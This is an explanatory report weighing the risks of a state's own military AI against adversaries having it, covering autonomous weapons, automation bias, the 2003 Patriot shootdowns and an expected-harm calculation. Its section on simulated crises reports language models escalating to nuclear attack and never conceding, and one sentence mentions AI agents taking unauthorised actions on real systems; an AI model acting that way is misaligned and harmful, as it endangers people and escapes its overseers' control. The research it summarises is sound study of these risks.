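# Comparing the risks of a state's own military AI with those of adversaries acquiring it

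## What is being compared

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces, or people working for them, use in weapons, targeting, planning, intelligence, cyber operations or command. A state that builds it accepts own-programme risk, the expected harm from its own systems through accident, escalation or misuse. A state also faces adversary risk, the expected harm from a hostile state or group having military AI, whether or not it builds its own. The usual argument for building is that adversary risk is much greater for a state without military AI.

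In Washington, "adversary" mostly means China and Russia, while in Beijing it mostly means the United States. The same drone programme is therefore an own-programme risk in one capital and an adversary risk in the other. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States and China, and much of what outsiders know about Chinese and Russian systems comes from American officials, who have an interest in protecting their budgets.

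Proliferation is the spread of a military capability to states or groups that did not have it. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard study-group paper, describes two ways this happens with AI. Smaller states license commercial models that they could not afford to train, and militias or terrorist groups obtain capable models that developers have released openly. More possible adversaries can therefore acquire military AI without any new state setting up a laboratory.

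### Four examples

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department has used nearly that wording since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. There is still no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Such a weapon does not have to contain AI, as an official acknowledged in the department's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), although AI is likely to play a growing part.

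American policy classifies weapons by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", an operator picks the target or group of targets and the weapon carries out the attack, as with a fire-and-forget missile. With a human "on the loop", the weapon picks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation. The Congressional Research Service points out that the United States does not prohibit this last type, contrary to many news reports. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", and the government has called "appropriate" a flexible term. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. A government's promise to keep humans involved may therefore mean anything from approving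 each strike to approving a mission.

The most obvious danger of an autonomous weapon is that it attacks the wrong target. The 2012 directive listed possible causes, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced when the directive came out: human error, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications, failures between operator and machine, and enemy cyber attack. Several of these are ordinary engineering faults. Failures that an enemy deliberately provokes are harder to deal with, since testing against known methods of attack may not reveal them.

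In target recommendation, a form of decision support, software proposes targets or actions and a human formally decides. The Pentagon's Maven system grew out of a 2017 project to pick out objects in drone footage. Israel's Lavender and Gospel draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone video, according to Mishra and colleagues. The main worry with such systems is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own judgement or the evidence should override it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine unless someone first defines which decisions are reserved for people.

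Some analysts think the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is already in the wrong place. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that any software able to select targets and direct force without further human action should count as an autonomous weapon, even if it runs on a server far from the drone that strikes. Otherwise, safeguards apply to the munition but not to the software that selects the target. Bondar and Mande want such software fielded faster, not restrained, with clearer responsibility for it.

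A cyber agent is software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks with little human direction. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, and according to Human Rights Watch (2023), it also does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, report a common fear that AI will help attackers in cyberspace more than defenders. If so, the strategic danger is that each side has more reason to break into the other's networks early and to escalate quickly once a crisis starts.

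The fourth example is AI in nuclear warning and command, where it might search sensor data for signs of an attack or advise leaders on a response. The obvious danger is a false alarm, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe another. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the missiles and submarines that could still retaliate after an enemy's first strike. If AI lets one state track those forces closely enough to destroy them, the other may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no autonomous system and no computer malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is.

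### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category of AI risk, structural risk, because the nuclear case does not fit the older division into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is harm from a system behaving in ways nobody intended. Misuse risk is harm from people using a system unethically, most clearly when they mean to do damage. Structural risk arises when technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, so that even careful and well-meaning leaders come under pressure to take dangerous steps. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped to widen a war that many of them regarded as defensive.

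Structure also shapes how people build the technology. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive, and an oversensitive brake would have made the car look bad beside its competitors. The crash is hard to call simply an accident, because although nobody meant harm, better software alone would not have removed the cause. Most real failures will probably mix causes in this way, so the three categories are more useful for finding remedies than for sorting cases.

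Armed forces face the same pressure, but have no regulator overseeing them. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said he could see the United States pursuing autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and left it at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed". Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote him to show that policymakers can be well aware of the accident risk and still feel compelled to take it. Rivals who each reason this way are in a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

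### National programmes in late 2026

The United States is speeding up its adoption of military AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum justifies this by the risk from adversaries, stating that competitors deploy AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It also requires that systems be reliable and controllable. EPIC, a privacy-rights group, dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). According to CSIS, roughly $54 billion was requested for fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body founded in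 late 2025 with $225 million. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this rank needs authority from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

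China showed drones built to fly alongside fighter jets at a Beijing parade in September 2025. It is also developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input, two American officials told the New York Times in a report that The Indian Express ran as *Mutually automated destruction* (2026). It is uncertain how well any of this works. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study for the UN's disarmament research institute, cites an earlier Brookings judgement that outsiders cannot assess the maturity of Chinese systems with high confidence, and notes that those systems have not seen combat. Chinese diplomats call for "a prudent and responsible attitude", yet both Beijing and Washington declined to sign a declaration on military AI in February 2026, and VOA reports that the Trump-Xi understanding of that November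 on human involvement does not appear in any written statement. Russia and Ukraine have the most battlefield experience, but even specialists have trouble saying what exists. Bondar and Mande say in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U coming closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. France plans to spend €2 billion on defence AI by 2030. India, Israel and Iran are investing too, and widely available technology has allowed countries such as Turkey and Pakistan to enter the field.

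### The comparison as a sum

A small piece of accounting makes the choice easier to follow. Suppose a state must decide whether to build one particular system, and a single rival may field the same thing. If the state restrains itself, its expected loss is the chance that the rival fields the system anyway, multiplied by the harm if it does:

loss from restraint = q_r × h_r

If the state builds, it takes on its own-programme risk, and the rival may still field the system, with a different probability and a different amount of harm:

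loss from building = a + q_b × h_b

The values below are invented for illustration, in arbitrary units of harm. The last column gives the value at which the two choices would cause equal harm if the other values stayed the same.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| q_r | Chance the rival fields the system if the state restrains itself | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| h_r | Harm to the state if the rival has the system and the state does not | 20 | 17.2 |
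| a | Own-programme risk | 3 | 4.4 |
| q_b | Chance the rival fields the system if the state builds | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| h_b | Harm to the state if both have the system | 8 | 10 |

Expected harm is 0.5 × 20 = 10 under restraint and 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6 if the state builds, so building is slightly better, by 1.4. Having its own system lowers the harm the state would suffer from 20 to 8, which reduces expected harm by 6 at the original 50 per cent chance. The rival's greater likelihood of fielding the system adds back 1.6, and the risk from the state's own programme adds 3.

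The harm h_b can be lower than h_r because the state's own system may defend it, for instance by intercepting drones that arrive faster than human crews can respond. The system may also deter a rival, which has less reason to attack if it expects retaliation in kind. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American arms maker Anduril, which sells AI weapons, told the New York Times that Russia, China and the United States are all building them as a deterrent. How much the harm falls depends heavily on the system. Target-recommendation software, for example, does little against a hostile cyber agent. A state can sometimes lower h_r without acquiring a similar system, by buying jammers or hardening its networks, which strengthens the case for restraint.

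The chance q_b can differ from q_r because the rival reacts. After the Beijing parade, according to officials cited by The Indian Express, the Pentagon concluded that its combat drones lagged China's and pressed companies to catch up. Anduril then started production at an Ohio factory three months ahead of schedule. On this account, the parade sped up US production, but only by three months, and the factory would evidently have opened anyway. In principle, q_b could also fall below q_r if the rival judged the contest hopeless or accepted a mutual limit.

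### What the sum leaves out

Work's position is to wait, and to build only if the rival does. American officials have similarly said in public that competitors' choices may compel the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Waiting avoids own-programme risk for now and gives the rival less to react to, but if the rival builds, the state is exposed to something like h_r until it catches up. A two-way comparison between restraint and building leaves out this option, whose appeal depends on how quickly the state could build if it had to.

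The sum includes only harm to one state. It leaves out civilians in third countries where larger powers test their weapons, and neighbours who later face a militia with the same technology. Including them can change the result. If building the system added 2 units of expected harm to other countries, the total expected harm from building would be 10.6, and restraint would be the less harmful option. A government may decide that those people are not its responsibility, but that is a moral choice rather than a mathematical one.

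A sum of expected harms leaves out some objections to autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Part of their case concerns outcomes, such as operational failures or attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. The US government replied in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may be right, and if so it would lower a. But it would not answer the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is.

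The last difficulty is estimating the numbers. Governments classify their budgets, many programmes are still in research, and it is unclear which country is furthest ahead. Suppose q_r is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The risk from restraint then ranges from 6 to 14, and a government can conclude almost nothing from a margin of 1.4. Own-programme risk may be harder still to estimate, because its worst part is a war that has not happened. Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war.

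## Accidents and escalation in a state's own military AI

The risk from a state's own military AI, the term a in the sum above, is hard to estimate partly because it has several unrelated causes. A system can face conditions unlike those in its training data, its operators can accept a wrong output, or it can react to an enemy's system faster than anyone can intervene. Researchers have run experiments on how people use machine advice and on how language models behave in simulated crises, but they still rely mostly on hypothetical cases to study clashes between opposing systems.

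### Failure in unfamiliar conditions

A machine-learning system learns to recognise vehicles from thousands of labelled images, with training adjusting the model until its answers match the labels. This process does not ensure that the model uses the features a soldier would use. If most of the enemy tanks in the images stand among trees, the model may come to rely partly on the trees. It then does well on similar images but badly in a desert, where it still returns an answer because it cannot reliably recognise that the scene is new.

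*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a less obvious case, in which developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. They adjust the model after each test and retest it, so the version they approve is the one that suits Europe best. That version may perform poorly in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes.

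Armed forces have always had to test weapons in peacetime and hope that the results hold in war. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, AI makes this harder because its performance can drop sharply after changes that would seem irrelevant to a person, and engineers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular answer. Performance can also deteriorate after deployment without operators noticing. Researchers have documented such brittleness well in civilian AI, but the battlefield examples are scenarios of how a failure could happen and cannot be used to estimate how often failures would occur.

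### Operators who defer to the machine

Armed forces usually address this worry by leaving the final decision to a person. That works only if the person catches the system's errors, which tends to become less likely over time. Checking a system that is nearly always right takes effort and almost never changes the result, so the operator checks less carefully. The rare wrong output often looks much like a correct one, and the operator approves it.

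The Military Times opinion piece *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) illustrates the habit with a medical radiation machine that kept halting with poorly explained error messages. Operators had to press a key to continue, dozens or even hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

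Frequent false alarms created the habit in that case, but a very accurate system can create it too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Improving a system's accuracy may therefore make its operators worse at catching the errors that remain.

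### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two fatal mistakes involving the US Army's Patriot air-defence system during the American-led invasion of Iraq involved both of these problems. Patriot's radar detects and identifies objects, a computer manages the launch, and the missile flies towards a predicted meeting point that the ground station can update by radio. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described this as automated operation with a human override. The crew therefore has to recognise an error in time to stop it.

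Two of 11 Patriot launches in 2003 brought down allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense, a defence news site. They hit a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three crew members.

Patriot's engineers wrote its classification rules by hand instead of training it on data, but in the Tornado case it still failed in conditions that its rules did not suit. The computer misclassified the jet, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. Rules fitted to the known threat from Iraq would have been much narrower. Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles, so most of the objects Patriot could misclassify were friendly.

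The inquiry also found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained mainly on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. They could have overridden the computer's classification, but they accepted it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

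*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares two air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology quite differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification, and that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed even if they don't prevent every mishap.

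Trusting automated systems less is not always safer. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser equipped with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Psychologists call this error, the opposite of trusting a machine too much, "algorithm aversion".

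### Cadets and the general public

Kahn and colleagues tested future officers for both errors. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 of 529 invited cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

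In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 per cent for the public (143 of 1,592). Those totals include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

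Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was still in training (4.6 per cent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

The results on algorithm aversion are less informative. Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds counted, but as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, some people may have been confident in their first answer. The totals also roughly equal the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they probably include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI.

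The finding on automation bias is moderately encouraging. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training helps, but they did not test this, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent accuracy in practice against 52 per cent. The experiment measured only whether people accepted bad advice, not whether they failed to act when a machine raised no alarm. No lives depended on the answers, and an officer who handles hundreds of recommendations a day in a war might do better or worse. Even an officer without automation bias will pass on a system's mistakes if the army's procedures require staff to trust it more than its accuracy warrants.

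### Exchanges at machine speed

Human checks are of little use if events move too fast for them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI weapon that patrols a tense border, mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. Suppose the other side also has an autonomous weapon, which correctly classifies this fire as an attack and responds. From then on, both systems may be working as their designers intended, and each new shot makes the situation look more like a war.

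The amount of damage depends on how much faster the machines are than the people supervising them. If each system takes two seconds to return fire, and a commander needs a minute to notice the exchange, understand it and order a halt, the two systems will have fired about 30 times between them before the order is given. If jamming has cut the link to the weapons, the order may not arrive. Even after a halt, neither government can easily prove that the first shot was a mistake. Designers could build in a pause before any return fire, but the weapon would then lose some of the speed the state bought it for.

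Nuclear weapons are the most dangerous case. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises James Johnson's argument that AI could leave less time for decisions and make each side's behaviour harder to read. Both changes would undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on.

One strategic argument for delegating the launch decision itself is that a threat to retaliate is more believable if no leader can back down at the last moment. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility because they reduce human control. But leaders would also be unable to stop such a system from launching after a false alarm. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He thinks they are more likely to help select targets, assess escalation and draft messages to the other side, all of which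 could influence a leader who still makes the formal decision.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't experiment with real crises, so they have put language models into simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from 2023. In each run, a single model played all eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers ran each combination of model and starting situation ten times.

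Scores for the models' actions ranged from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack, with posturing at 4 and non-nuclear violence at 28. All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation later, even in a scenario that began without conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02.

In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks about 7 per cent of the time. It ended its explanation for one attack with "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear attacks were rare among the models that had received that training. In the same scenario, they made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 never chose one.

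Instructions account for part of this behaviour. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to think about de-escalation strategies before acting, its average score fell from 6.37 to 2.76 (57 per cent) and nuclear attacks stopped. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, reduced the score by up to 48 per cent.

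Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their evidence comes from one model and ten runs per setting, and they did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims. If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve escalation, careless or hostile wording could presumably also increase it.

A model's aggressiveness is hard to judge without knowing what people would do in the same position. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the same crisis. The players advised the US president while an American carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. They first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon, then planned what to do after it had misfired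 and caused Chinese casualties.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were no closer to people. GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the AI weapon for automated targeting more readily than the experts did, but all three models also had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon. Human teams that began with de-escalation turned to aggressive actions 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models, with wide margins of error.

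The discussions differed more clearly. Simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A leader who consulted such a system for a range of opinions would mostly get the same opinion.

Payne's results are more alarming. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

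Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In open-ended games against the other models, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game. When the scenario set a time limit, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of them.

Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen. Only that player learned that the escalation was an accident, so the opponent could not directly distinguish it from a deliberate attack. Models reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale.

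The game's rules partly explain these numbers. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. A player that backed down lost territory and got no credit for avoiding a nuclear war. Payne acknowledges that the victory conditions are artificial, that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that newer models may behave differently.

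### From a game to a command chain

Simulations can show that a model sometimes recommends nuclear use, that a deadline changes its behaviour, or that two models handle the same crisis differently. Those findings are good reasons to test a model under many conditions before a command staff relies on it.

These studies cannot give the probability of a war. In a real command chain, a recommendation passes through analysts, lawyers, commanders and political leaders, who have other information, can wait or telephone the other side, and have to live with the result. They might reject a reckless recommendation, or they might come to follow the software with little thought, which Rivera and colleagues warn would leave it effectively in charge. A more realistic experiment would give serving officers a model's advice during a long crisis exercise and compare their decisions with those of officers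 without it, but none of these studies did that. AI agents have also behaved in unintended ways outside games, taking unauthorised actions on real computer systems in 2026.

### The case that AI reduces error

Supporters of military AI reply that it should be compared with people, who get tired, frightened and confused. Software can search far more data than a human staff and may be able to direct a strike more precisely. The Vincennes case supports their argument, since on Kahn and colleagues' account nearly 300 people would have lived if the crew had trusted the computer.

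The evidence that AI saves time and labour is fairly strong. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps using the Maven system matched an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

Neither example shows that AI makes fewer mistakes. Matching the older cell with a hundredth of the staff is a gain in efficiency, and a commander can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. American forces struck thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender had only seconds to approve a strike were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders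 were willing to accept. If so, the number of wrongful strikes depended heavily on rules set by people, which better software alone would not have changed.

The argument from fatigue has a similar weakness. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, points out that systems that reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over their judgement. Elbaum and Panter, who favour adoption, add that speed and a lack of emotion can be drawbacks in a crisis, when leaders may need to imagine the other side's position or slow events down. The case for AI is therefore stronger for narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as identifying an aircraft, than for judging what an adversary intends.

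### The effect on the sum

Making a state's own military AI safer strengthens the case for building it. In the invented example, building led to a loss of 8.6, compared with 10 for restraint. If better testing cuts a from 3 to 1, the loss from building falls to 6.6, and building's advantage over restraint grows from 1.4 to 3.4.

The gain may be smaller in practice. Operators may check a more reliable system less often, and a state's tests on its own weapons cannot stop a rival's weapon from misreading a warning shot. If those effects leave *a* at 2, the total for building is 7.6, still well below the 10 for restraint. But if the state cuts its testing short, perhaps to keep up with a rival, *a* could rise above its break-even value of 4.4, making restraint the better choice.

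## What a state risks if its adversaries have military AI and it does not

A state that holds back from military AI may face a rival that did not. People who think this is worse than the dangers of the state's own systems usually rely on four premises:

1. Rivals will get comparable systems whatever the state does.
2. The systems give whoever has them a large military advantage.
3. Rivals would use them in worse ways.
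4. The state's own systems reduce the harm that rivals can do.

In the invented sum, the first premise means q_r is high and building barely changes it. The second and third make h_r large, and the fourth makes h_b much smaller than h_r. The first premise depends on how quickly military AI spreads, and the third on how much one trusts each government.

A state that cares only about its own security does not need the third premise, because a rival that obeys every law of war can still defeat it. It still needs the second, because if the systems give little advantage, it loses little by going without them. It also needs the fourth, because if its own systems offer no protection, it takes on the risks of its own programme without benefit.

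### The argument in its supporters' words

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted a version of this argument as policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, the department described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and required its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the memorandum, did not define alignment or estimate either risk. AI researchers generally use the word "alignment" for how well a system's behaviour matches what its designers or users intend, so imperfect alignment would cover at least some of the failures that make up own-programme risk.

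He ordered that the newest commercial models be in use within 30 days of their public release. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth also wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI. He was therefore deciding how fast to extend a lead, a much narrower question than whether to have military AI at all. Someone can believe that h_r is enormous for a country with no military AI and still doubt that a few more months of testing would add much to the danger.

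Two months later, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) was more cautious in its *Annual Threat Assessment*. It wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage" and named China, which aims to take the lead by 2030, as the most capable competitor. But it also wrote that engineers must reduce the risks of AI autonomy before anyone deploys it broadly, which is close to the reverse of Hegseth's priorities. Its chapter on AI does not cover how moving first would affect the outcome of a war.

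Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, finds software weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. After the Pentagon restricted Anthropic's products in a dispute over limits on their military use, an unnamed senior official who had recently left office likened stopping Mythos completely to "unilateral disarmament". Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* relays the remark from a New York Times report. According to the same report, the National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence, tests Mythos on US military networks and uses it to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

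Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar claim in November 2026, though only about cyberattacks, not weapons in general. He told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use, according to Reuters' paraphrase in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

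Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly fears AI but supports arming democracies with it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubts that human institutions are mature enough for the power AI will give them. He still argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He thinks that if democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian governments would continue, because nobody can enforce a halt. In his dealings with the Pentagon, he insisted on excluding domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei sells AI to governments and so has an interest in the argument, although the exclusions put some of that business at risk.

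China worries Amodei most. In passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls it the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, argues that this is a strange reason to build American weapons, since Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. American weapons would do little for them. Fear of a rival government is a reason to arm only to the extent that it could use its AI against other countries.

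A Chinese planner could apply all four premises to the United States. American intelligence agencies report that China and Russia regard the United States and its allies as aggressors.

### Five kinds of harm

The most direct risk is defeat in battle. AI can help an army find targets faster, keep its drones on course when the enemy jams them, and control more weapons with fewer people. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler (2026) cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation in Ukraine raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army without such guidance would need about five times as many drones to get the same number through. One Ukrainian firm sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. The strikes are still imprecise, so a drone that reaches its target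 may not destroy it.

A rival might also get what it wants without fighting. If both governments expect the side with better AI to win a war, the weaker one has reason to make concessions before it starts. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that many countries are now more willing to use sabotage, assassination and other deniable methods short of war, though it does not attribute this to AI. In May 2026, Bessent described a mild form of leverage from AI, saying that Washington could have useful discussions with China about AI "because we are in the lead", according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication. By his reasoning, a government that fell behind would have to bargain from a weaker position.

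Disinformation can serve the same purpose, but Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that neither the 2026 assessment nor the Senate hearing on it gave meaningful attention to AI in election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024. The Trump administration had dismantled federal work against misinformation in the meantime, so the lack of attention is only weak evidence that the danger has shrunk.

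Cyber intrusion was a serious problem before AI. Chinese hackers penetrated American communications and infrastructure networks in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. American intelligence agencies also judge that China and Russia are preparing access to networks that they could disrupt later. As Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard (2026) told senators in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that AI would probably accelerate such threats, and that both attackers and defenders would use it. Her example was an extortion campaign in August 2025 in which hackers used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions. Defense One called the campaign "China-run", but Gabbard named no country in her published statement. If criminals were responsible, the case is weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces can do.

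A nuclear deterrent can lose much of its value without being attacked if a rival can track the missiles and submarines it relies on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry about this kind of tracking, which is most dangerous for a state that has no comparable system and cannot tell how much its rival sees. The danger looks distant for the United States, whose intelligence agencies still call its deterrent secure. China may feel it more strongly. The same agencies think Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defence system, will make the United States more willing to start military action in a crisis. Golden Dome would intercept missiles in flight rather than find them before launch, but the result for China would be similar, because fewer of its weapons would reach their targets.

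The last kind of risk is attack by armed groups and criminals. Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, argues that cheap drones and AI let small states and non-state groups "punch above their weight", and that both can now hit American forces far behind the front. Amodei fears a biological attack that could cause millions of casualties, although he thinks one is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible.

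### How large the advantage is

The 2026 war against Iran comes closest to a test of the second premise, since American forces used AI for targeting on a scale that Iran probably could not match. An official cited by Steckler said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If those figures are right, staff could process targets much faster than the forces could or would attack them, so processing them even faster would have added little.

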